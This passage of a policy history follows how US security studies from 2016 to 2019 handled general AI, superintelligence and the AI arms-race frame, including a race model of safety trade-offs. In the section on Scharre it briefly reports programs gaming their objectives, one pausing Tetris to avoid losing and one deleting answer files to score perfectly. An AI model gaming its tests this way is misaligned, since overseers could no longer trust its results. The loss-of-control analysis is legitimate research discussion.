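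It is a poor answer to Bostrom because his argument doesn't need a machine that sets its own goals. The system that calculates the decimals of pi has one final goal, chosen by its makers. Even if it were autonomous only in the rule-following sense, it could be dangerous if it were capable enough and pursued that goal without limit. JASON made a stronger point when it described AGI as "capable of sustaining long-term goals", which is close to one of Bostrom's assumptions, and noted that no such machine existed.

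JASON called claims of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed". It said they came from dire predictions about AGI, "one small area of research within AI", and did not match the directions in which the field was advancing fastest. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, was in the middle of a revolution, but JASON saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

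This treats AGI as a small community of researchers, but the worry was about a level of ability. Although the community was small and making little progress, people in the busiest part of the field who never used the term could just as well build machines with general abilities. In that case, the Pentagon could not use the size of the AGI community to judge how close such machines were. An analyst in 1935 could have made a similar mistake by judging the prospects of nuclear weapons from the number of physicists working on bombs.

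JASON's own account of deep learning gives this objection some support. In its example of a street scene, software could identify the people, work out their poses and recognize that one was playing an accordion, but no machine could yet discuss whether a passer-by was going to put money in the musician's tip bag. Even so, the scientists saw "no clear, bright line" between what the software could do and abilities that people might still think required general intelligence. They considered it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could handle the tip-bag question, given enough data on human behavior. Elsewhere in the study they wrote that the new techniques "may impact AGI only modestly". Both statements are hedged, so they do not quite contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the second would not have expected the first.

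The study also covers safety better than its most quoted sentence suggests. The sponsor had asked whether anyone could verify that AI agents would "do what we want them to do", and JASON replied that methods for checking this were "immature". Bostrom's argument starts from the same problem but applies it to a far more capable machine. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist who took the danger seriously, had briefed the group in July 2016 on "Prospects for General Intelligence", but the passage on existential threats quotes Hawking and Musk instead.

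Much of the public first heard of the study through a summary. Steven Aftergood, who broke the story, wrote in Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017) that sentient machines were "far over the horizon, and may be permanently in the realm of fiction". JASON had written that AGI was "not currently a rapidly advancing area", a claim only about the present, and had defined AGI by tasks and goals rather than sentience. Because Aftergood's sentence comes between quotations from the study, a hurried reader could easily mistake his words for JASON's conclusion. The newsletter's publisher, the Federation of American Scientists, later produced its own report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026).

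### How "at least decades" became "many decades"

In April 2018, the Congressional Research Service repeated the forecast in a report to Congress on AI and national security. The report, by an Air Force fellow named Daniel Hoadley, said that all current AI was narrow and that "experts generally agree that it will be many decades" before general AI. The footnote's only source is three pages of the White House report.

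Those pages do not quite support Hoadley's sentence. The Council's phrase "at least decades" sets a minimum, while Hoadley's "many decades" is a longer estimate. Someone who expected general AI in 25 years could have accepted the Council's wording but not Hoadley's. His sentence also leaves out the earliest date in the Council's footnote, 2030.

*Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018) is the transcript of a hearing that two House subcommittees held in June 2018 to learn the difference between narrow and general AI. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the session, explained that a machine that excels at poker could not park a car, named three science-fiction films and said that AGI was decades away. She also raised the possibility that people might lose control of their creations, and said that scientists were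 discussing it, "as farfetched as that sounds". Then she turned to cybersecurity, privacy and jobs, which she said concerned her constituents more in the short term.

| Date | Who | Words | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council, covering letter | "very unlikely" within "the next 20 years" | None in the letter |
| October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council, main text | "not be achieved for at least decades" | Consensus of private-sector experts; a footnote gives 2030 to centuries |
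| April 2018 | Congressional Research Service | "many decades" | The White House report |
| June 2018 | Barbara Comstock, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology | "decades away" | None |
| November 2019 | Congressional Research Service | "many decades" | The White House report |

The last row is the most telling. When Kelley Sayler updated the Congressional Research Service report in November 2019, she updated the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $927 million in 2020, and replaced the figures for private investment. She kept the forecast almost word for word and cited the same three pages, although the source was now three years old. A forecast about the distant future can stay in a document long after anyone has checked it, because it doesn't go out of date as visibly as spending figures do.

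Two other studies from 2019 excluded the subject in different ways. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory slides limited their study to narrow AI, which they defined as computer systems that augment human intelligence through tasks such as perceiving, learning, abstracting, reasoning and acting. This definition is broad enough to include a machine that could do everything a person can, as long as it was helping someone. The slides excluded general AI only by using the label "narrow AI" and adding a line underneath it that ruled out general AI.

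RAND, by contrast, did not need to distinguish narrow from general AI. Congress had ordered a study of AI in the Pentagon, and in December 2018 the head of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked RAND for an independent assessment. Tarraf and colleagues (2019), in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, consulted the congressional staff who had drafted the law and turned its language into three objectives. According to RAND's research brief, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, the study "was not bound by precise definitions". It assessed how well the department could build or buy AI, test it and keep it running on a large scale. The client's question gave analysts no reason to discuss machines that nobody could buy yet, so it would be wrong to count the study as an example of the argument from narrowness. By March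 2025 the Senate was asking RAND about other things, and Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, testified on *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025).

### The argument from narrowness

Most of these authors stated only a piece of the argument, usually the forecast. The White House report contains all of it:

1. All present AI is narrow.
2. Progress in narrow AI does not add up to general AI.
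3. General AI is decades away.
4. Policy should deal with what is near.
5. So current policy can mostly leave superintelligence aside.

Calling present systems narrow is a classification. The claim that narrow progress does not add up to general AI is a theory about how research advances, the date is a forecast, and the rule about policy is a judgment about priorities. Evidence for one of these may not support the others. For example, an author can be right that today's systems are narrow without knowing when that will change.

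### Is everything that exists narrow?

Between 2016 and 2019, all AI was narrow in the sense that nobody had built a machine with human-level competence across a broad range of tasks. But this is less informative than it seems, because nearly every conceivable machine, including some very dangerous ones, falls short of JASON's strict definition of general AI. A system that could break into computer networks, design a virus and persuade officials, but could not fold a shirt, would not meet the definition. Yet it would be strange to call that system narrow, so analysts who divided all AI into narrow and general had no suitable category for it.

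The boundary between narrow and general AI also moved. In 1997 a *New York Times* article, which JASON quotes, said that if a computer beat a human champion at the board game Go, it would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol. JASON judged that this had involved no "breakthrough in general machine cognition", only neural networks combined with extensive search and practice. It listed the pattern among its findings, writing that the boundary between AI and AGI "keeps being shifted by AI successes, and will continue to be".

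There is a good case for reclassifying a task as narrow after a machine masters it. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly through very fast search, and it never became anything but a chess computer. People had been wrong to think that chess required general intelligence, and they may have been wrong about Go. However, if observers call every task narrow as soon as a machine can do it, "all present AI is narrow" will remain true almost regardless of what machines learn to do, so it is no reason for reassurance. And if task after task turns out not to need general intelligence, perhaps the dangerous ones do not need it either.

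### AlphaZero and the claim that narrow progress does not add up

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, was the hardest system to classify as narrow or general. The program started with the rules of a game and no examples of human play. It played against itself, at first at random, and adjusted a neural network to predict which moves were promising and who would win. Within a day of training on thousands of specialized chips, it beat the strongest existing programs at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so the network that had learned chess could not play Go.

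Each of AlphaZero's trained networks was as narrow as Deep Blue, able to play only one game, but the algorithm that trained them could learn a whole class of games. The documents of the period never settled whether "narrow" described the trained network or the algorithm, because the distinction had hardly mattered with older software. Deep Blue's programmers had built chess into the machine, so neither the program nor the method behind it could learn Go.

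The Council's reason for thinking that narrow solutions would not generalize was the "apparent need to develop specific methods" for each application. Fourteen months after the Council's report, AlphaZero used one method for both chess and Go, where the field had previously used quite different ones. The best chess programs had relied on fast search and on rules for evaluating positions that people had tuned over many years, an approach that had failed at Go. AlphaZero therefore fits one of the Council's own milestones rather well, a single method covering applications "that previously required multiple methods".

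A skeptic could still reasonably reply that all three games have fixed rules, a board that both players can see and a clear winner, and that a computer can easily play millions of them. War and office work have none of these features. AlphaZero also needed people to supply the rules and restart training for each game, so nothing it learned from chess helped it with Go. Transfer learning was supposed to add that ability. AlphaZero's results were not enough to support a forecast that AGI was five years away.

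Generality comes in degrees, and research on narrow problems had just produced more of it. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made this case in his written testimony for the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing. He wrote that people usually sort AI by the number of tasks it can do, but should also ask how hard the tasks are. In trying to solve harder problems, he argued, researchers had "ended up creating increasingly general learning systems", because they let the machine learn more for itself and supplied less human knowledge. Neural networks now led in image recognition, speech recognition and translation, fields that had once used different methods. He also mentioned a language model that had learned from 7,000 books without anyone labeling the right answers. Two years later, a later version of that model, GPT-3, could attempt many different tasks without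 separate training for each.

Brockman was not neutral, since his company existed to build AGI and benefited when people thought it was possible. But most of his evidence was public, and a think tank with one technically trained analyst could have checked it.

### Was general AI decades away?

The National Science and Technology Council's evidence for its forecast was mainly expert opinion and the long record of premature excitement, but that record is a reason to distrust forecasts in general. Elsewhere, the Council's report cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than coin flips. It also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Those researchers might still have agreed to "at least decades", but would probably have objected to "many".

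Forecasts in this field were also sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. JASON wrote in 2017 that self-driving vehicles were "limited less by technology than by policy", but engineers then spent years more on the technology. The scientists had been too optimistic about vehicles that were already on the road. Their error should have made everyone less confident in predictions about general AI, which did not yet exist, whether those predictions said it was near or far off.

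Brockman told the subcommittees that, by OpenAI's estimate, the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a total increase of about 300,000 times. The historical trend in computer hardware would have produced an increase of about 12 times over the same period. OpenAI expected rapid growth to continue for at least five more years without any new kind of computer. These figures did not yield a date for AGI, and Brockman did not know whether the growth would be enough to reach it. He thought it "unwise to be too confident in either direction".

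His position was more defensible than the Congressional Research Service's, and it required no inside knowledge. Hoadley could have written that most experts expected general AI to take decades, that some thought it possible by 2030, and that forecasts that far ahead were unreliable. All three points were in the White House report. Expectations have since changed considerably. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of current and former officials, found that the median respondent was 90 percent confident of AGI by 2040.

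### Should policy wait for what is near?

Even if general AI had been certain to take 20 years, the government might have needed to start preparing much sooner, depending on how long the preparation would take. The National Science and Technology Council reported that major advances in computer science had often needed 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If methods for controlling general AI also took 15 years, and general AI arrived in 2036, at the end of the 20 years in the covering letter, researchers would have needed the basic ideas by 2021.

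The Council could accept this arithmetic because it still asked for more long-term research and for somebody to watch the milestones. Its claim that the right policies were almost the same whether or not a government feared superintelligence is fairly convincing for 2016. Both kinds of government would have wanted more AI safety research, better computer security and officials who understood the technology. The claim is weakest on monitoring, which matters much more to a government that thinks the danger may be real.

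Later authors dropped the milestones. The Congressional Research Service report tells Congress that general AI is many decades off, but not which developments should change that estimate. Without the milestones, a provisional judgment reads like a settled fact, and a reader in 2019 had no way to tell that one of them had arguably been reached. At the June 2018 hearing, twenty months after the Council had recommended monitoring, Brockman's main request to policymakers was still that they "start measuring progress in this field".

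## 2017 to 2021: Putin's remark, China's plan and the arms-race frame

When Greg Brockman asked Congress to start measuring progress in AI, security analysts were already doing so, mostly by comparing countries. Two events in 2017 had encouraged these comparisons. In July, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Over the next few years, many officials and analysts treated AI mainly as a contest between states, in which the chief danger was falling behind. This arms-race frame sidelined superintelligence whatever analysts forecast about general AI, because a writer could expect AI to transform the world within a decade and still worry only about which country would develop it first.

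### What Putin said, and Musk's reply

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin spoke in Yaroslavl at an "open lesson" on choosing a career. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), the organizers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. The children saw videos about nuclear icebreakers, a space launch center and telemedicine. In his opening remarks, Putin told them that some countries had larger populations or better technology than Russia, and added that he meant competitors, not enemies.

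Later in the lesson, Putin called AI the future of all humankind and said it brought "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict". He then made his famous claim that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, pointed out that some of the press had wrongly reported this as a plan for Russian conquest. Putin went on to say that it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", and promised that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how as it shared its nuclear technology. A country that is behind has reason to dislike a monopoly, so the promise may not mean much, but the whole remark is closer to a warning than a boast. Ball (2020), in *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, quotes Putin making the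 point again in Moscow in 2019, when he said that the world would belong to whoever could "establish a monopoly" in AI.

Three days after the lesson, Meyer connected the remark to superintelligence in *Fortune*, noting that Bostrom and Musk also feared a monopoly, held either by whoever built the first superintelligence or by the system itself.

Musk replied to Putin on the same day as Meyer's article. Futurism's *AI Goes to War* (2017) reproduces his two main posts. In one he wrote that "competition for AI superiority at national level" was the most likely cause of a third world war. In the other he wrote that "one of the AI's" might start the war if it decided that striking first was the most likely way to win. TurnTo23's *Elon Musk predicts World War III* quotes him as saying that North Korea, which was testing nuclear weapons at the time, should be "low on our list of concerns for civilizational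 existential risk".

One of the two posts describes states fighting over who is ahead, which fits the arms-race frame exactly. In the other, a machine starts the war, but it does so to help its own side win. Neither post describes Bostrom's scenario, in which the machine pursues a goal that no country would endorse. On this occasion, the best-known popularizer of the superintelligence risk described the problem mostly as international rivalry.

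### China's plan

China's State Council had released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. In the English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says that China must build a "first-mover advantage". It set goals for three dates:

| Date | Goal for the technology | Goal for the core AI industry |
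|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies leading the world | More than 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | China is the world's primary center of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) |

In the plan, the council also called for civilian and military researchers to share their results and for AI to support military command and decision-making. But it acknowledged weaknesses, including China's lag in high-end chips and core algorithms and its shortage of top researchers.

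American readers paid less attention to what the council wrote about safety. The council asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, an early-warning system for AI security and, by 2025, the ability to assess and control AI's security risks. It also named "robot alienation and safety supervision" as international problems that China would study with other countries. The passage does not explain "robot alienation", but in Marxist writing, alienation means that the things people make come to dominate them, so the phrase could refer to machines that escape human control.

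Little can be concluded from the phrase, which takes up part of one sentence in a long document on industrial policy, and "controllable" in Chinese technology policy can mean free of dependence on foreign suppliers. Still, the document that Americans cited most often as proof of a race also contained an offer to discuss AI safety, and a diplomat could easily have found out whether the offer was serious.

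### The race in American security writing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had helped to popularize the term "AI arms race". They wanted to prevent such a race, and their open letter of July 2015, quoted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), asked "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". Three years later Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, used the same term while asking for more investment. There might be such a race, he complained, "but we're not yet in it".

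Some articles on the subject opened with Putin's remark. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), published in the *Texas National Security Review*, begins with it and credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 report cites both the remark and China's goal for 2030.

CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes Putin's remark twice, first in full and then with an ellipsis in place of the sentence about threats. Shortening it was not dishonest, since the report had already given the full version, but later writers mostly used the short one. The report also shows that the remark had little to do with Russia's actual position. It puts AI investment within Russia at about $12.5 million, well below the United States and China, and below even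 India.

The authors were more worried about China. They wrote that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 had been a kind of "Sputnik moment" for Beijing, a public shock like the Soviet satellite launch that started the space race. They feared the United States would not have its own until China had "a decisive edge". They thought competition in AI could be more intense than the space race because it involved many countries and companies instead of two superpowers.

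CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), published two weeks earlier in the same series, concluded that the United States would "have to move quickly to keep ahead of potential competitors". Gregory Allen, a specialist on China's AI strategy, was one of its authors. Andrew Yang, a presidential candidate, said in a Democratic debate in late 2019 that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". Tim Hwang and Alex Pascal objected to Yang's remark in *Foreign Policy* (2019) and named the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created the year before, as another source of arms-race talk.

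### Why the frame left little room for extinction risk

The frame rests on four assumptions:

1. The actors are states. AI is something that a state has more or less of, as it has oil or ships.
2. The loss to avoid is second place.
3. Caution is a form of delay, and delay helps the rival.
4. The remedies are therefore those that speed a country up or slow its rival down, chiefly money, talent and export controls.

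In the arms-race frame, the actors are states, so every serious threat comes from another state's intentions. Suppose an American laboratory built Bostrom's pi-calculating machine a year before a Chinese laboratory could. An analyst using the frame would count this as a US victory and would have no reason to ask whether the American laboratory could still switch the machine off.

The CNAS report on strategic competition illustrates the second assumption. It states that falling behind in AI "would present a risk for U.S. global economic and military leadership", where "risk" means a loss of rank. A catastrophe that killed everybody would not change any country's rank, so an analyst who tracks only rank would not count it as a risk.

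The other CNAS report shows how analysts using the arms-race frame viewed caution. It describes six possible outcomes of automation for countries, from shared abundance to mass unemployment. In one, called "fall behind", countries resist AI for fear of disruption and stay stable, but lose growth and competitiveness. The report is about jobs, so it would be unfair to expect a superintelligence scenario, but none of the six shows a country that held back and turned out to be right.

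The CNAS report on strategic competition ends with eleven recommendations. They include more government funding, better technical education, immigration rules that attract AI researchers, protection of intellectual property and limits on the export of sensitive technology. CNAS also wanted a program to track AI progress around the world, to reduce "the risk of strategic surprise". In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council had wanted officials to watch for signs that general AI was approaching. The CNAS program would watch for signs that a rival was pulling ahead, though one office could have done both jobs at little extra cost.

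The arms-race frame left some room for safety. CNAS warned that countries eager to be first might neglect safety and reliability, and it recommended more money for AI safety and teams of testers who attack a system before the military uses it. These were good recommendations, and few other institutions were making them to the same audience. However, CNAS was concerned with "AI-driven accidents, both in the commercial and military sectors", and wrote about narrow AI throughout. The report does not discuss superintelligence or explain what a government should do when the advice to hurry conflicts with the advice to be careful, which is the central problem if the technology might be fatal.

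### "Racing to the Precipice"

A different account of the race was available four years before Putin's lesson. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assumed that the first true AI would be extremely powerful, so that each team had a strong incentive to finish first. They then asked how much safety the teams would give up in order to win. Their model has five rules:

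- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
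- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A large µ means skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can benefit by changing only its own.

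Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and the highest enmity, *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start at total safety. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so the team gains about 0.01. It also takes on a 1 percent chance of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, which loses it 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival reasons the same way.

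As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. Further cuts stop helping when both teams reach *s* = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Cutting another point would then add 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to a team's expected payoff by improving its chance of winning, and subtract 0.005 by making its AI more likely to fail. Because both teams cut equally, each still has an even chance of winning, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Both would have done better if they had stayed at total safety, but a team that stayed there alone would have fallen behind.

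If enmity falls to 0.5, beating the rival is worth half as much, so a team's gain and loss from the first cut in safety are both 0.005. Neither team has a reason to start cutting, and the chance of disaster is zero. The general formula for teams that know nothing about capabilities is *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

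| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every column of the table, the danger rises with more enmity and with more teams. But adding teams can lower the danger in a case the table doesn't cover, when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

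Less intuitively, teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, so with *e* = 1, a lead of 0.1 means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

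The information result depends on the model's assumption that a team with even the smallest lead is certain to win. Nicholas Emery, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this assumption in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads decide the race. If luck plays a larger part, publicity tends to help, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. EA Forum's *AI race* notes that publicizing the original result is also risky, because teams who believe ignorance is safer may become secretive, which makes it harder for them to trust one another.

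The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also gives a skeptic no reason to believe in the danger, since it assumes that careless development might cause a disaster. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, but a real laboratory might skip precautions because it sincerely thinks they are unnecessary.

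The model is useful mainly because it leads to different advice from CNAS's. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects, whereas CNAS's export limits and protection of secrets would probably increase enmity. A defender of those policies could fairly answer that export controls might reduce the number of serious competitors and lengthen the leader's lead, and in the public-information version of the model a long lead is safe. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 takes no risks, but only because it uses its entire lead on precautions. The model therefore supports the argument that the United States should be far ahead so that it can slow down, but the CNAS recommendations did not include slowing down.

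### Objections from inside the security field

Some security analysts disliked the arms-race frame early on. Elsa Kania, who had helped translate China's plan, accepted that the great powers were competing over military AI. But she argued in her 2018 Defense One article, *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, that dealing wisely with the technology required "reframing the current debates". That year, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. Ó hÉigeartaigh came to the subject from studying existential risk, and Armstrong and colleagues had thanked him for comments on their model.

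Heather Roff, also at Cambridge, attacked the comparison with the nuclear arms race in a 2019 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Bulletin's introduction described AI as many technologies, probably with mostly civilian uses, and reported her view that the arms-race frame was inaccurate and potentially dangerous. CSET's *Mainframes*, an analysis of the rhetoric used about AI, cites articles on both sides of the dispute in its notes, including one from 2020 titled "Explained: The Artificial Intelligence Race is an Arms Race".

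Paul Scharre of CNAS made the fullest case in *Killer Apps* (2019), arguing that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everybody to deploy unsafe systems. He imagined a government that builds an AI able to break into enemy networks undetected, suspects that a rival is building one too, and cuts the testing short. A race could therefore harm its winners as well as its losers. Scharre wanted more money for safety research, less talk of arms races, and discussions with China and Russia about uses of AI that risked escalation or loss of control. His reasoning was close to that of Armstrong and colleagues, but the disaster he described was smaller.

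*Killer Apps* is also the only one of these objections to openly dismiss something like superintelligence. Scharre wrote that the risks of AI "aren't something out of science fiction; there's no need to fear a robot uprising", and that the real threat would come from humans. He gave no reason. In his defense, a robot uprising is how films portray the fear, and the machine Bostrom describes never rebels. But most readers of a foreign-policy magazine would have missed that distinction and taken the sentence to cover the whole subject.

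The dismissal fits badly with some of the essay's own evidence. Scharre described a Tetris program that avoided losing by pausing the game just before it would have lost. Another program deleted the files that held the correct answers to its test and received a perfect score. Each program satisfied its instructions in a way its makers did not want, without being malicious or broken. This is the problem Bostrom describes, in systems too weak to do any harm. Someone who takes these examples seriously could still think that superintelligence is far away, but would need to argue that there is "no need to fear" a much more capable system of the same kind.

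Two years later, Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* concluded that there was no AI arms race under the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in military spending. Ordinary growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25. One estimate put American defense research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

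The test is reasonable for weapons, but it would miss a race between laboratories. Scharre noted that most spending on AI was private and correctly took this as further evidence that the competition was not over arms. But because that spending was private, companies could race to build AGI at any speed without affecting the number he was using.

Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less secure. His main example was that if one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other side may have to do the same, until neither side's leaders can control a war or end it. Stock markets already suffer sudden crashes when automated traders react to one another. Exchanges have rules that halt trading, but no one can halt a war that way.

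He also showed how schedule pressure can lead to deaths. Under such pressure, the program developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The example strengthens his case because the program had no rival to beat, and fear of China could lead to worse results than an ordinary funding deadline did.

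Scharre named three dangers in the paper's summary: faster warfare, less human control and accidents with poorly tested systems. All of them can happen with narrow AI, so readers who thought superintelligence was nonsense could accept them. That probably made the argument more persuasive at the Pentagon. It also meant that even critics of the arms-race frame were mostly arguing about accidents in war.

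### Could the frame have included superintelligence?

The idea of a race between states is compatible with superintelligence. Bostrom's argument depends on one competitor gaining a decisive lead, and Putin's claim that the leader in AI would rule the world is one of the few statements in the mainstream security debate that assigns AI that much power. An analyst who accepts that claim needs only one more premise to reach extinction risk, which is that the leader might not control what it has built. Armstrong and colleagues added that premise in 2013 and kept everything else about the race.

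Comparing AI to electricity probably did more than the word "race" to keep extinction risk out of the discussion. CNAS wrote in 2018 that AI was "more akin to electricity or the combustion engine" than to a nuclear weapon, and Scharre used the same comparison in 2021 to argue against the arms-race frame. The comparison suits narrow AI, which has thousands of uses and is not itself a weapon, but electricity has no goals and cannot resist being switched off. The nuclear comparison was worse in most respects, as Roff argued, but people who remembered the Cold War understood that a country could win a nuclear arms race and still be destroyed. That was the one feature of the nuclear comparison that resembled Bostrom's warning, and the critics lost it when they rejected the comparison for its real faults.

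The arms-race frame logically excludes superintelligence if an author assumes that AI will remain narrow. A contest over image recognition and logistics software can cause accidents and perhaps wars, but it cannot produce a machine that takes over. This assumption explains much of why the CNAS reports of 2018 left out superintelligence. An author who drops the assumption can still overlook the danger by treating "leading in AI" and "controlling AI" as the same thing. After 2023 some analysts began to call for a race to AGI itself, which brought general AI into the frame as the goal of the race.

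## 2017 to 2019: Security studies that took transformative AI and catastrophic accidents seriously

Most security writing of these years treated leading in AI as much the same as controlling it. A few studies from Harvard, The Hague, RAND and CNAS in 2017 and 2018 examined whether the leading country's own AI might harm it. These studies described the argument about superintelligence or borrowed parts of it, but they covered accidents far more than extinction and rarely discussed how an accident might lead to extinction.

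### The Belfer study and its four precedents

In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 132-page study for Jason Matheny, who then ran IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and later became CSET's first director. Allen and Chan (2017) asked how the government should manage a technology that could transform war. (The Congressional Research Service used the same title for a report a year later.) Gregory Allen later co-wrote the 2018 CNAS reports, so he contributed to both the arms-race literature and one of its exceptions.

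Their method was to look back at four technologies that had already changed war and see what governments had learned from managing them. The precedents point in different directions:

- Nuclear weapons give a sense of scale. According to Wired (2017), one of the study's conclusions was that AI's effect on war and international relations could rival theirs.
- Aircraft show how hard it is to ban something useful. Diplomats tried in 1899 to keep them out of war and failed. Allen and Chan expected military AI to be "as irresistible as aircraft" and thought that preventing its wider use was probably impossible.
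- Cyber weapons spread widely, because poor countries can build them as well as great powers. The authors expected the same of drones and ground robots.
- Biotechnology offers a more hopeful precedent. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and most countries later joined a treaty against them, while civilian biology kept growing. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly continued its program.

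These are sensible precedents for the politics of AI. They are much less useful for understanding superintelligence, because none of the four technologies could pursue a goal against its owner's wishes. An escaped pathogen can't plan, but it comes closest because it copies itself without human control.

Allen and Chan wrote that "speculative but plausible hypotheses" suggest that general AI, and especially superintelligence, poses "a potentially existential threat to humanity". They hedged this claim heavily but treated the risk as a real possibility. Six months earlier, JASON had told the Pentagon that such claims seemed "at best uninformed". Two parts of the national security establishment had commissioned advice on AI and received incompatible answers about whether it might threaten humanity's existence.

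Press coverage left out the studies' qualifications. The Washington Times (2017) opened its article by saying that AI "ultimately could destroy humanity", then moved on to robot assassins, driverless car bombs and swarms of explosive drones. Earlier that year, Motherboard's headline on the JASON study had said that AI would not threaten humanity. Someone who read both articles would have thought that one group of experts working for the government had dismissed the danger and another had confirmed it.

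Allen and Chan set three goals for policy: preserving US technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial uses, and reducing catastrophic risk. They wanted the Pentagon to invest in ways of attacking other countries' AI and defending its own. They also recommended dedicated AI safety organizations in the Pentagon and the intelligence community, research on fail-safe designs, and a research institute that would do for AI what RAND had done for nuclear strategy. These measures would have been worth taking even if superintelligence were impossible, which probably made them easier to recommend.

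But the first goal can conflict with the third, because a government that hurries to stay ahead may cause the catastrophe it wants to prevent, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

### A Dutch ministry looks to mid-century

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies discussed superintelligence at greater length. De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) examined what AI would mean for the defense of small and medium-sized countries in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, which received financial support from the Dutch Ministry of Defense. They complained that most thinking on the subject was incremental and assumed that future armed forces would look much like today's and do much the same things.

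*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (2017) uses a grid as its main tool for working out what a country like the Netherlands should do about AI. The grid combines three levels of AI (narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence) with four layers of defense: the armed forces themselves, the ministry that supports them, the rest of the government's security work, and a wider "ecosystem" of companies and citizens. The report considers what the country should do in each of the resulting boxes. According to the report, most of the existing literature dealt only with narrow AI in the hands of today's armed forces.

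They defined general AI about as strictly as JASON did, as a machine that matches the full range of human performance on any task. They reported that most experts expected it by mid-century and superintelligence relatively soon afterwards.

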